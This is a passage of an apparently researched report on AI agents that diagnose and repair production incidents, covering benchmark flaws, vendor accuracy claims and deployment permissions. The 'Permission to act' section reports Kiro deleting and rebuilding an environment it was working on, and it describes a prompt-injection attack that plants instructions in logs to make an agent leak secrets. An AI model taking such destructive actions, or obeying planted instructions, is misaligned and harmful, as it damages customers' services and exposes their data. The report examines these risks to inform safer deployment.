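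*DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on faults in data systems, also finds that some correct answers are lucky guesses, and it notes similar results for coding agents.

### Labels that the data may not support

Sometimes the recorded cause may be impossible to find. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* examines three failures from OpenRCA's bank:

- In Bank 0, the recorded cause is high memory use in a database. Its memory was about 98% full before, during and after the fault, so nothing marks when the fault began.
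- In Bank 60, the cause is a full disk on one server. Thirteen components behave abnormally, many of them more so than that server, which does not appear in the traces.
- In Bank 47, the cause is high processor load in one of two components that look nearly identical. The labeled one actually responded faster during the incident.

Labels like these are hard to check, because people who already know the answer can easily find a pattern that fits it. It is more reliable to test whether an engineer who does not know the label finds the same cause.

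Traversal chose three cases out of 335 and benefits from doubts about a test that general models are getting better at, so we can't estimate from its examples how many labels are bad. The examples still suggest that the maximum achievable score is below 100%, perhaps well below. If a fifth of the causes were impossible to find, a perfect investigator would score about 80%, or slightly more with lucky guesses.

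Traversal also points out that OpenRCA leaves out software releases and configuration changes, which often settle a real investigation. This omission makes the test harder than real work, but the smaller volume of data makes it easier. Agents can scan OpenRCA's gigabytes of files directly, whereas large companies produce petabytes of telemetry a day.

### Averages that hide differences between systems

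A company chooses an agent for its own systems, but a leaderboard usually averages scores across several systems. Hu, Liu and Fu tested how often such averages mislead in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026). They ran 16 older diagnosis methods on 11 sets of failures from three benchmark families, including OpenRCA. These methods use statistics rather than a language model to rank metrics or services by how suspicious they look.

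For each pair of published methods, the researchers compared the average lead with its spread, meaning the standard deviation of the lead from one system to the next. Here are two pairs, with leads in percentage points:

| Lead | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO over CIRCA | +6.4 | +14.4 | +23.2 | +14.7 | 8.4 |
| CausalRCA over RCD | +7.5 | −21.3 | +4.8 | −3.0 | 15.9 |

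BARO's average lead is larger than the spread of that lead, and BARO wins on all three systems. CausalRCA loses on average but wins on two of the three systems. Fourteen of the 15 leads that were larger than their spread held on every system, while six of the eight leads that were smaller than their spread reversed on at least one system.

Language models can swap ranks in the same way. On Cloud-OpsBench, GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 10 points on OnlineBoutique but trailed it by 15 on TrainTicket.

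Small changes in the data can affect scores even more. A second set of failures from Sock Shop included measurements of disk activity, which the first lacked. BARO's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 6.7%, because it ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the fault. In another set, the testing program read a different data file from the one its documentation described. This reversed the ranking of two methods without producing an error message.

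Hu and colleagues also tested three simple rules. One takes the components with a metric that jumps well above its normal level and picks the one with the largest relative change. It was right 92.8% of the time on the first Sock Shop set, better than every published method. When a rule this simple scores highest, the test may be measuring how visible the faults are more than the quality of a method's reasoning.

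### How far a fixed procedure gets

SREGym's developers ran a similar check on their own benchmark. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with no language-model agent. A program collects the state of the system, groups it by component and summarizes signs of trouble. Jev, a model that can only choose from options it is given, picks the component most likely to be at fault. The program then collects more detail, Jev selects the evidence that best supports the diagnosis, and the program assembles the report.

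The pipeline tried to diagnose each of 21 faults five times in an earlier version of SREGym-Lite. Of the 105 diagnoses, 80 passed (76.2%), and the median time was 14.6 seconds. The Jev calls for all 105 cost an estimated $0.15.

In one fault, new copies of a web server kept running out of memory. Their configuration allowed 256 MiB, but a rule that edits programs as they start had reduced the limit to 16 MiB. Four other such rules were decoys. The collecting program detected the difference in limits and identified the one rule that applied to the server, so Jev only had to choose the right component and piece of evidence.

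Su and colleagues acknowledge that the collecting program did much of the diagnosis. They knew what kinds of faults their test contains, which probably helped them decide what to collect. A script written by someone without that knowledge might do worse, especially on an unfamiliar system.

If a fixed pipeline can diagnose three-quarters of the faults, an agent that diagnoses 80% has shown little beyond thorough data collection. The five faults that the pipeline failed to diagnose on every attempt are a better test of an agent's ability to investigate. The pipeline doesn't repair faults, so its score isn't comparable with the end-to-end scores on the leaderboard.

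### How little 17 out of 17 proves

Even a perfect score on a small test is compatible with frequent failures. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is q. The chance that it succeeds on 17 independent faults in a row is (1 − q)^17. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)^17 = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

An agent that repaired all 17 SREGym-Lite faults could still fail on about 16% of incidents. That figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound, and the most likely rate is much lower. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 faults without a failure, and ruling out one above 1% would take 299.

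Repeated attempts at the same faults add less precision to a score than their number suggests. Su and colleagues' pipeline either passed all five attempts at a fault or failed all five, so its 105 diagnoses provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. The 95% range for its success rate is therefore about 55% to 89%, compared with about 67% to 83% if all 105 were independent.

The calculation also assumes that the 17 faults are a random sample of the incidents an engineer would face. But researchers chose them, and they may be easier or harder than the incidents at a particular company.

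### Which reasoning failures persist

Scores also depend on which mistakes a test gives agents a chance to make. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) studied those mistakes in 48,000 runs of six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. The task was simpler than real work because each model received ready-made alerts and a map of the system, and had only one fault to find. Even so, the best model's three guesses included the right component and fault type in at most 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other.

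They identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure:

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming causes without support; relying on weak evidence; clinging to the first hypothesis; logical fallacies; self-contradiction |
| Specific to diagnosis | Misreading metrics; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
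| Procedural | Keeping a belief after evidence has refuted it; treating imagined tool results as real; endless speculation; repeating steps without progress; arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 labeled these failures in 3,073 of the runs. Four were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: sticking to the first hypothesis, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping refuted beliefs. Runs with one of these four failures were at least 45% less likely to produce a correct answer. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, since a difficult case could produce both.

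Riddell and colleagues also found that removing traces often improved accuracy, so more data can lower a weak model's score. With traces included, the models concentrated on the many alerts about calls between services and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

These models are much weaker than today's best, so the practical question is which failures remain. Lu and colleagues' study helps answer it by comparing two newer models in the same agent on the same 500 cases. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages. One wrong diagnosis can involve several failures.

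| Failure among wrong diagnoses | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong diagnoses | 104 | 50 |
| Did not check the resources of a specific component | 66 | 17 |
| Misread what the telemetry meant | 64 | 43 |
| Did not compare with a healthy period | 54 | 13 |
| Clung to an early hypothesis | 36 | 14 |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 34 | 21 |
| Named a kind of fault outside the permitted list | 21 | 41 |
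| Gave up on a source after an error or empty result | 13 | 0 |

With the stronger model, failures to gather evidence fell by about three-quarters. Sticking to an early hypothesis also became less common, and Sonnet rarely kept repeating the same kind of query. But misreading fell by only a third. A typical misreading reverses the direction of a fault between the calling service and the one it calls. The stronger model also named faults outside the permitted list about twice as often. Lu and colleagues class this as fabrication, though it may matter less in a real incident, where no such list exists.

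The same pattern appears with better instructions. Lu and colleagues built a set of prompts and tools that remind an agent to look at neglected evidence and check its conclusion. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test they tried. On one of the tests, the share of runs in which the agent gave up on a source of evidence fell from 15.1% to 4.7%, but misreading did not fall significantly.

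Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the best models, and there is less evidence on its successors. GPT-5.5's errors in CTBench included choosing the wrong fault mechanism and locating the fault in the wrong part of the network, usually when it already had useful evidence. GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.726 on Blast Radius Bench suggests that it also still has trouble working out what caused what. Models will probably overcome their weakness in collecting evidence before their weakness in interpreting it.

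### What a sound test would contain

A sound test would start from what was known when an incident was first reported. Tran and colleagues prepared public reports from five cloud systems this way, removing later information and any sentences that revealed the cause. Two people then labeled each report independently. Their agreement on the root cause and other main fields, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.9 for Microsoft's and Google's reports but only about 0.64 for GitHub's and Atlassian's. So even careful readers can disagree about what cause a report gives. The reports also contain no telemetry, so a full test would have to pair them with recorded data, source code and a history of recent changes.

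The test should also have these features:

- **Recoverable causes.** Engineers who do not know the label should be able to find the cause from the evidence provided.
- **Varied cases.** Some should have vague reports, several faults or no fault at all.
- **Separate scores.** The component, the mechanism, the supporting evidence and the causal chain should each have their own score, so that a lucky guess is visible.
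- **Two baselines.** A fixed script and skilled engineers should attempt the same cases.
- **Results for each system and case.** Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on diagnosis methods and found none that released enough to recompute all its main comparisons.
- **Hundreds of different faults.** Repeated attempts should measure consistency and should not count as extra faults.

Recorded incidents give every agent exactly the same evidence, but agents can't try repairs on them. They can on a live system, though the same injected fault may be mild in one run and severe in the next. A good test would probably use recordings to compare diagnoses and a smaller set of live incidents to check repairs.

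## What happens when agents investigate real production incidents?

Agents now investigate thousands of real alerts every day. Few of the many published figures on their performance include a comparison group, and nearly all come from companies that sell the agent or the model inside it. The best-controlled result is a 10% cut in the time Google's engineers take to mitigate an incident. The best-documented accuracy rate is 86%, for Amazon's agent on Amazon's own incidents.

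### Google's randomized test

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a tool that runs when an engineer declares an incident. A language model searches monitoring data, logs, playbooks and records of similar past incidents, then gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. The engineer does the rest. Google ran an A/B test and found that the mean time to mitigate was 10% lower with the tool than without it.

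This is the strongest field evidence because a proper A/B test assigns cases at random, so the incidents that got a hypothesis should be no easier than the others. But the paper doesn't report the number of incidents, the margin of error or when timing starts. Google also sells the Gemini models behind its tools.

A 10% gain is small compared with most vendors' claims. The hypotheses could often have been right and still saved little time, since engineers may have reached the same conclusion just as quickly, and knowing the cause does not always speed up the repair. An average can also conceal large differences between incidents. If all incidents were equally long, a tool that saved 40% of the time on a third of them and added 5% to the rest would produce a gain of 10%.

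Google's other, much larger figure is for its Investigation Dashboards, which reduced the mean time to mitigate by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. The dashboards collect the relevant evidence for each incident on one page, using more than a hundred automated checks written by product teams. The paper does not describe a randomized comparison for this result. Teams tend to write checks for failures they have seen before, so the supported incidents may be easier than the rest. Some of the gain also comes from older machine learning that spots anomalies in charts and nearly tripled the number of findings.

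### AI Operator and exact answers

AI Operator, Google's first-responder agent, has run on thousands of incidents. Under Google's autonomy levels, it acts alone on minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical operations. The paper on AI Operator gives no overall accuracy. It shows one run in which the agent diagnosed and mitigated the problem and one in which it did neither. After the failed run, a language model used to grade the agent filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

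Every night, Google runs its agents on a rolling set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and a fixed script checks whether the mitigation matches the verified answer, down to the exact program and version. An agent that acts alone has to be this specific because undoing the wrong release could break a healthy service.

Google scores these answers by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's proposed mitigations that are right, and recall is the share of the needed mitigations that it finds. Suppose 100 incidents each need one mitigation, and the agent proposes one for 60 of them and gets 54 right. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 54%. Low recall would be less dangerous than low precision, and this agent could still be useful because it can pass the other 40 incidents to engineers.

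Exact matching can also reject good answers. If engineers undid a release, an agent that redirected traffic would be marked wrong even if that would have worked equally well. Because the exact match applies to the mitigation, even a published score would not show how often AI Operator finds the root cause.

The incidents may also be harder than an unfiltered sample of alerts. In a companion article, Malesevic and Heiser, two of the paper's four authors, write that Google sees no need to replace conventional automation that already works, so many of the simplest alerts may never reach an agent.

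### Amazon's thousand incidents

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by two employees of Amazon's cloud division AWS, reports that AWS DevOps Agent had handled over 1,000 live incidents inside Amazon since August 2025 and that its root-cause analysis succeeded in 86% of them. Amazon checked the diagnoses manually with the teams whose on-call engineers had responded to the incidents.

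With a thousand incidents, the sampling margin of error is only about two percentage points. The larger doubts are about which incidents were included and who judged them. Teams with well-documented systems may have adopted the agent first, and the graders knew they were judging a product their company was about to sell. However, one speaker's remarks suggest that incomplete diagnoses counted as failures, which would make the standard fairly demanding. Nobody measured how often engineers' first diagnoses of the same incidents were right, so it is unknown whether the agent's 86% matches their accuracy.

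The same speaker argued that even the agent's failures saved time, because it had already explored dead ends that an engineer would have tried. That is plausible when the agent shows its evidence, but a confident wrong answer can send an engineer after a new false lead.

The talk also describes a test by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank's staff had taken more than five hours to diagnose a network incident. Given the same context a few days later, the agent found the cause in 15 minutes. The test at least compares the agent directly with engineers, but the bank selected the case and already knew the answer.

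In March 2026, AWS announced that customers and partners who had tried the agent reported 94% root-cause accuracy. The announcement doesn't include the number of incidents or the grading method, so the figure doesn't show an improvement on 86%.

A different Amazon team uses Kiro, the company's coding agent, to investigate failures in the service that runs Kiro. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes thousands of completed runs. It gives no accuracy rate, but its examples show what a finished investigation looks like.

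In one incident, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from a language model were stalling midway. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence. It had ruled out several explanations but left two, a bug and a shortage of capacity, and the engineer had to decide what to do next. That is a good start for an engineer who has just woken up, although most tests would count an answer with two possible causes as wrong.

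In the other, more impressive example, a different model was failing, apparently everywhere, which suggested a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request went and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated sections. It then checked whether those sections had different quotas and found a hidden bug in another system that the service depends on. Somarouthu admits that an engineer could have done all this, but not during an incident on a weekend night, across dozens of accounts.

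### SRE-1 on 49 hard cases

ResolveAI, which sells an AI SRE, has published a much lower but more informative success rate. In November 2026 it introduced SRE-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that it trained to find the causes of production alerts. The company started from an open-weights model and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that leads to success. This raised the success rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8% on the same incidents and with the same tools.

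The test had 49 difficult live cases, and the model investigated each one five times, so the two rates correspond to about 17 and 95 successes in 245 investigations. Because repeated attempts at the same case are not independent, the margin of error on the 38.8% could be as large as 14 points, which is still far too small to explain the improvement.

During training, ResolveAI limited every tool to data that existed when the alert fired. Otherwise, a model investigating an old alert could find that engineers rolled back a release an hour later and that the errors then stopped. It could then name the release as the cause without diagnosing anything. Reinforcement learning would make this problem worse, because it rewards whatever leads to the right answer. The model would learn to look for the fix, which doesn't exist yet when an alert is new. However, the limit also hides evidence that builds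 up while a real incident continues.

In ResolveAI's tests, five combined SRE-1 investigations matched the strongest general model at a lower cost. The company does not name that model, give its score or explain how it combined the five investigations. If SRE-1 needs five investigations to match that model, one SRE-1 investigation is probably less accurate than one by the general model.

The same announcement reports "up to 95%" root-cause accuracy for ResolveAI's full product when customers use it. This is probably so much higher than 39% because the 49 cases were chosen to be hard, the product adds a good deal to the model, and "up to" describes the best result rather than the usual one.

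ResolveAI also quotes an engineer at Salesforce, who says that the product closed more than 70% of one team's paging alerts in the first few weeks of a dark launch. In such a trial, the agent works on every alert and records what it would have done while engineers stay on call as before, which allows a direct comparison on the same alerts. But closing an alert is easier than explaining it, especially if most alerts are harmless, and the announcement doesn't include the number of closed alerts that warranted waking an engineer. Salesforce isn't neutral either, because its venture fund co-led an investment in April that valued ResolveAI at $1.5 billion (Resolve AI, 2026).

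### Devin Oncall and other customer reports

Apart from a perfect score on SREGym-Lite, Cognition's evidence for Devin Oncall consists of customers' accounts. Rachleff and colleagues report that it handled half of the incidents at the investment platform AngelList from start to finish, and that it identified the right root cause 3.5 times as often as Sky, AngelList's in-house tool. If both tools worked on the same incidents, that ratio means Sky was right at most 29% of the time, but Devin Oncall could have been right 90% of the time or only 35%.

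At Reducto, a software company, Devin noticed a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident before the main alerts fired. At RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, Devin extracts vehicle identifiers and times from customers' reports, pulls the matching logs, and sorts the issues for engineers to review. Much of this work comes before diagnosis, but it saves engineers time, and one RV Tech team moved several engineers back to product work.

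Other vendors offer similar evidence. Resolve AI (2026) and AWS quote their customers, and Metaview reports on its own use of Devin. Grafana Labs describes one of its own incidents in *A tale of two incident responses*. Shan and Ratchford present Datadog's agent, Bits AI SRE, in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*.

| Reported by | User | Result | What the figure covers |
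|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Western Governors University | Resolved in 28 minutes instead of 2 hours | One incident; the 2 hours are an estimate |
| AWS | Zenchef | Investigated in 20–30 minutes instead of 1–2 hours | One incident; the 1–2 hours are an estimate |
| AWS | Another customer | Mean time to recover fell from 9.07 to 3.25 hours | Infrastructure incidents before and after adoption |
| Resolve AI | DoorDash | Time to root cause fell by up to 87% | Best case |
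| Metaview | Metaview | Triage time fell by 80% | The company's own engineering team |
| Grafana Labs | Grafana Labs | Root cause found 3.5 times as fast | One incident |
| Shan and Ratchford | Datadog's customers | Time to resolution fell by up to 95% | Best case |

The third row is the most useful because it compares measured averages, although the mix of incidents may have changed between the two periods. The single incidents show what agents can do, but companies rarely publicize failed investigations.

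The largest claimed reductions in resolution time can't be typical. By Snowflake's figures, investigation takes 120 of the 145 minutes between the start of a complex incident and its repair. An agent that investigated instantly would cut the total by 83%, to 25 minutes. A 95% reduction would leave about seven minutes, less than detection alone takes. A customer could reach 95% if the investigation would otherwise have taken a whole day, or if the agent also sped up detection and repair.

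Datadog could publish better evidence. It collected real incidents from hundreds of its own teams, saved the telemetry, and had the responders label the incidents. Its agent investigates each incident, and a language model calibrated against human judgments grades the investigation as a pass or fail. Shan and Ratchford report that the current version of the agent does best on this test, but they do not give its success rate.

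### Why real incidents are harder than test cases

Field results are sometimes higher than test scores. Amazon's 86% is above the best score on most public tests, perhaps because many ordinary incidents are easy. But an agent that repairs every fault in a small test can still do worse than expected in production, and the companies that run such agents largely agree on why.

One problem is a familiar weakness in reasoning. Rachleff and colleagues write that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. Datadog had the same problem with an early version of Bits AI SRE. When a program kept crashing, the agent concluded that the program had run out of memory. That was true, but an engineer with only that answer might add memory and see the same crash a week later. A later version found that unusually large messages had used up the memory,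 then looked for why the program handled them so badly. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, likewise finds models excellent at reading logs but weak at telling causes from correlations.

Cognition's remedy is a second agent that reviews Devin's reasoning during the investigation. It looks for specific errors, such as dismissing telemetry that contradicts the theory or mistaking a failure's trigger for the underlying problem. For example, it treats a recent release as only a lead until there is an explanation of how the release could have caused the symptom. Devin still decides what to examine next.

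Large volumes of data make this weakness worse. Shan and Ratchford describe an incident in which Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, had fallen behind. An early version of Datadog's agent made 12 tool calls, and one of them found the cause, a sharp rise in the time needed to record which messages had been processed. But the other results included critical errors in a different service, and when the model summarized all the results together, it gave the wrong cause. Because the additional searches had made the answer worse, Datadog redesigned the agent to test one hypothesis at a time and read only data relevant to it.

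An agent at a real company also has far more places to look than one working on a demonstration shop. Somarouthu says good triage means knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first. Much of that knowledge is specific to the company, such as which alarm is badly tuned or which log records a certain kind of error. The Kiro team gives its agent this knowledge in 107 written playbooks. The agent first sees only an index and opens a full playbook when an alert matches, because loading them all would fill its limited working memory with instructions for alarms that had not fired.

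Documentation helps an agent only if it is correct. At Western Governors University, AWS's agent used internal documentation that the staff had not known about to trace a failure to a function's configuration. But at Kiro, faulty documentation misled the agent. The agent now corrects the documents after engineers correct it.

Access is a more mundane obstacle. An engineer who uses an agent on a laptop gives it their logins and answers its questions. An agent that starts work in the middle of the night has no one to do either, so the company must arrange its access in advance. Metaview describes an "enormous" difference between pasting logs into a chat and letting the agent query the monitoring system, because one search often turns up an identifier that the next search needs. Its engineers found that most of triage consisted of querying the right systems in the right order, though they had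 assumed it depended on experienced judgment.

The last obstacle is that companies often fail to record what caused their past incidents. Snowflake's customers complete only 30% of their root-cause analyses. In ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, Arnaud Lagarde, a vice-president at the alerting company PagerDuty, says that people capture very little knowledge when they have to write it down by hand. PagerDuty sells an agent that does the writing, but his complaint is consistent with the mislabeled postmortems at Microsoft. ResolveAI adds that the telemetry from an incident expires within weeks. After that, nobody can reconstruct the cause or use the incident to train an agent or measure its accuracy.

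### Specialized models or general agents

ResolveAI concludes from this that diagnosis needs its own models. Models learned to write code from billions of published lines, but no comparable public collection of incidents exists. Companies keep their incidents private, and no two run the same system. A larger general model will not supply the answer either, because the answer exists only in the running system. Finding it takes the right queries in the right order, and ResolveAI argues that a model must be trained to do this.

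Rachleff and colleagues take the opposite view. They built a specialized AI SRE at a company called TierZero, but now argue that a very good coding agent is enough if it has the right context, tools and ways of working. The Kiro team uses the same agent that Amazon ships to customers, with no model trained for the purpose. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, says that companies probably already have most of an AI SRE in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

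Part of ResolveAI's argument also applies to SRE-1, which starts with no more information about a new customer's system than a general model has, and so also depends on access and context. Training can add skill at choosing queries and interpreting the results, and the rise from 6.9% to 38.8% shows that a small model can gain a great deal of that skill. But five runs of SRE-1 only matched the general model, which evidently had much of the skill already, without any special training by ResolveAI. SRE-1's clearest advantage is therefore its lower price, which matters to a company that wants to investigate every alert.

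ResolveAI's best evidence for a specialized product is a comparison on 178 production alerts with verified causes. Its complete system solved about twice as many incidents as general coding agents. On the hardest third of the alerts, its root-cause score was 15% to 25% higher. These figures are hard to reconcile with ResolveAI's claim that its lead was widest on the hardest alerts, unless "solved" and the root-cause score measure different things.

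The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the notes and tools it was given. If ResolveAI's system had notes on each company and well-designed connections to that company's telemetry, while the coding agents had only basic tools, the result supports CNCF's advice about context as much as it supports specialized models. A fairer test would give all the systems the same notes and the same access to telemetry.

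Google uses general Gemini models but also relies heavily on versions it has trained further on its own data. Few other companies have enough incidents to do that. For most companies, the evidence favors starting with a strong general agent and working on playbooks, access and accurate records, which would also help a specialized product if they later bought one.

### Permission to act

A company can trust an agent's diagnoses without letting it change anything. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the Kiro agent's tool calls only read data, and the agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. The agent can draft a repair, but a person must review it. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of an engineer's time under these conditions.

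The same tool with wider permissions can do much more damage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report about a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. According to the report, AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them and did not require anyone else to approve the changes.

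Amazon disputes that AI was to blame and calls the outage a user error caused by misconfigured access controls. It says the outage affected a single cost-management service in one of two regions in mainland China. It also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that any other tool could have caused the same problem. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. Even on Amazon's account, the agent could do what it did because it had permissions it should not have had, and a better model would still need its permissions set correctly.

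Google's rules address this risk. Agents may not use their developers' credentials. They have their own identities and receive only the permissions a task requires, for as long as it requires them. Before carrying out an agent's action, the control system does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also checks that the action concerns an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress. Before it moves traffic away from a group of machines, it confirms that the others have enough capacity. The same checks apply to engineers.

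Undoing the latest release is usually the safest response to a bad change, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that it is becoming less safe as AI increases the amount of new code. If dozens of changes have gone out quickly, returning to an older version may also remove a security patch. An agent could therefore identify the bad change correctly and still cause harm by undoing everything that came after it. For this reason, Google wants more ways to switch off a single feature without touching the rest.

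Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, warns that people approve an AI's suggestions without checking them. Reviewing a repair in the middle of the night is hard even for an engineer who knows the code, and such engineers are becoming less common. At OneUptime, whose head appears in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), an agent writes the fix and then pages an engineer to approve it. The company's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of them.

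Budichenko also describes an attack that makes an agent's permissions matter even when it reasons well. An attacker gets an application to write a malicious instruction into its logs. When the agent reads those logs during an incident, it mistakes the text for a legitimate instruction and may reveal passwords or customers' data. Read-only access doesn't fully prevent this, because an agent that can read a secret may also be able to post it somewhere.

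ResolveAI lets its agent take over one type of alert at a time. The agent first works alongside the engineers on alerts they know well, and the engineers grade the decisions it would have made. It takes over a type only if its record on that type is good enough. If it fails to respond, the existing paging system still wakes a person.

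## What do practitioners and forecasters expect by 2030?

Most public forecasts about AI and incidents predict how many companies will use AI or how much of the work it will do. Few predict that agents will match skilled engineers, and the few that come close still leave people in charge of unusual failures.

The boldest dated forecast is from Birol Yildiz, chief executive of ilert, which sells incident-management software and AI SRE. He predicted in the DevSecOps Talks podcast episode *AI SRE and the End of 3 AM On-Call* that AI SREs would be as mature as coding agents by the end of 2026. The research firm Gartner expects 85% of enterprises to use AI SRE tools by 2029, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026). PagerDuty's *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (2026) describes a survey in which 62% of organizations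 expected an even mix of human and AI work over the next three years.

AWS's *Cloud Engineer’s Log, Stardate 2031* is a fictional account of an engineer whose agents handle overnight incidents. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, would not be surprised if agents could one day take on-call shifts, but gives no date.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Milestone if it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
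| Yildiz, in DevSecOps Talks | Skill: engineers are woken only when the agent fails | End of 2026 | First-responder parity |
| Gartner, in IT Brief New Zealand | Adoption: 85% of enterprises use the tools | 2029 | None |
| PagerDuty | Share of work: an even mix of people and AI | About 2029 | None |
| AWS | Share of work: agents resolve routine incidents | 2031 | First-responder parity, for many kinds of alert |
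| Palcuie | Skill: agents respond to incidents without people | None given | Full on-call parity |

The last column is generous, because it assumes that agents' results would be no worse than engineers'. None of the five forecasts specifies that.

### A prediction due this month

Yildiz expects companies to reach his goal in steps much like Google's levels of autonomy. At the first step, an agent would only read data. At the last, it would act alone on well-understood failures when its confidence in the diagnosis is high.

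In May 2026, Yildiz's own product was still near the bottom of that ladder. He said in the SE Radio episode *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) that there was always a human in the loop. In ilert's demonstrations, the agent diagnoses a failure, informs customers and applies the repair without help, but ilert warns the audience not to try this themselves and advises customers to give the agent read-only access.

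Yildiz also said that ilert could not properly measure how often the agent's diagnoses were right, because it relies on users to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and they don't press it. ilert does measure the agent's speed. Its target is four minutes, which gives an engineer two minutes to acknowledge the alert and two more to reach a laptop, but some investigations take ten minutes.

Whether the forecast comes true depends on what "mature" means for a coding agent. In the same interview, Yildiz said AI had generated about 95% of the code ilert committed in the previous month. By that standard, agents would have to resolve nearly all incidents. The published figures are lower, even though they come from vendors' announcements. Devin Oncall handled half of AngelList's incidents from start to finish, and ResolveAI's product closed over 70% of one Salesforce team's alerts in a trial.

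Yildiz's prediction looks more accurate if a mature agent is defined more loosely, as one that does most of the work while an engineer checks it. Coding agents also work under supervision, and ilert still has people review the code on critical paths. By that definition, some companies probably have a mature agent already. But Yildiz also said that engineers would be woken only if the agent failed, and that looks too early for the industry as a whole. Google, which has gone further than most, lets its agent act alone only on minor incidents.

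Yildiz bases his optimism on the limits of playbooks, also called runbooks. Companies have long relied on them, but they don't help with a failure that nobody foresaw. He gives an example from ilert. Security testers had found that an attacker might reach internal systems through a service that fetches metrics for customers' status pages. ilert blocked the service from contacting those systems, but the new rule also cut it off from its own database, so the charts stopped updating.

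Nobody would have written a runbook for this incident. An agent that knows only that "metrics are not working" has to work out which of several metrics-related services is meant, find the failed database connections in that service's logs, and look for a change that could explain them. Yildiz describes such a search in some detail but doesn't say how long the agent took on this incident or whether its first answer was right.

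The case was also fairly easy for a new kind of incident. The combination of events was unusual, but a recent change had caused the failure, and most investigators check recent changes first. An agent could do well on many such incidents and still struggle when nothing obvious has changed.

Yildiz expects engineers to face types of incidents they have never seen as agents write more code and people review less of it. He thinks these could "hit us hard".

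### An engineer's morning in 2031

In the Amazon log, dated April 3, 2031, agents resolve three overnight incidents before the engineer starts work: a slow payment system, a memory leak in a recommendation engine, and 14 machines that failed to renew their security certificates. The engineer spends the day writing policies for agents and discussing whether one of them has become too aggressive in cutting costs.

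AWS calls this "a thought exercise, not a prediction", and recommends its own agents at the end. The log is still more than advertising, because it includes several reasons for caution. Some of the engineer's colleagues think agents have reached their limit, and that people will still have to handle new failures and ambiguous trade-offs. In the log, two agents, each correctly following its own policy, spent several minutes undoing each other's work, as one removed machines to save money and the other added them back to improve speed.

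The imagined company also keeps some limits on every agent, however well it has performed. For example, no agent may shut down more than a fixed share of capacity in one action or approve an increase in its own permissions. Every month, engineers handle simulated incidents without agents to stay in practice.

Even in this favorable scenario, agents five years from now have reached first-responder parity for a wide range of familiar failures, but not full on-call parity. The forecast for familiar failures may be too cautious. Agents already repair injected faults of roughly this difficulty in tests such as SREGym, and in most companies, limited permissions and trust keep them from doing so as much as limited skill does.

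### Why Anthropic still employs on-call engineers

At the QCon London conference in March 2026, Palcuie said plainly that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents. He argued that Anthropic would be the company most likely to make this work, because it trains the model and has unlimited use of it, yet his team was hiring reliability engineers in three countries. His employer profits when people think highly of Claude, so a negative answer from him is stronger evidence than a positive one would be.

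Palcuie divides incident response into four stages, borrowed from a theory of air combat: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means explaining the observations. He considers models superhuman at observing but does not trust them to orient.

Palcuie's best example of observing comes from New Year's Eve 2025, when requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail. Claude traced the errors to image-processing code that had been in use for weeks. It then read some of the failing requests and saw that they contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had started sending such requests that night. They were among roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same email template, and the rest had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team responsible for the code and would not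 have thought to call the fraud team.

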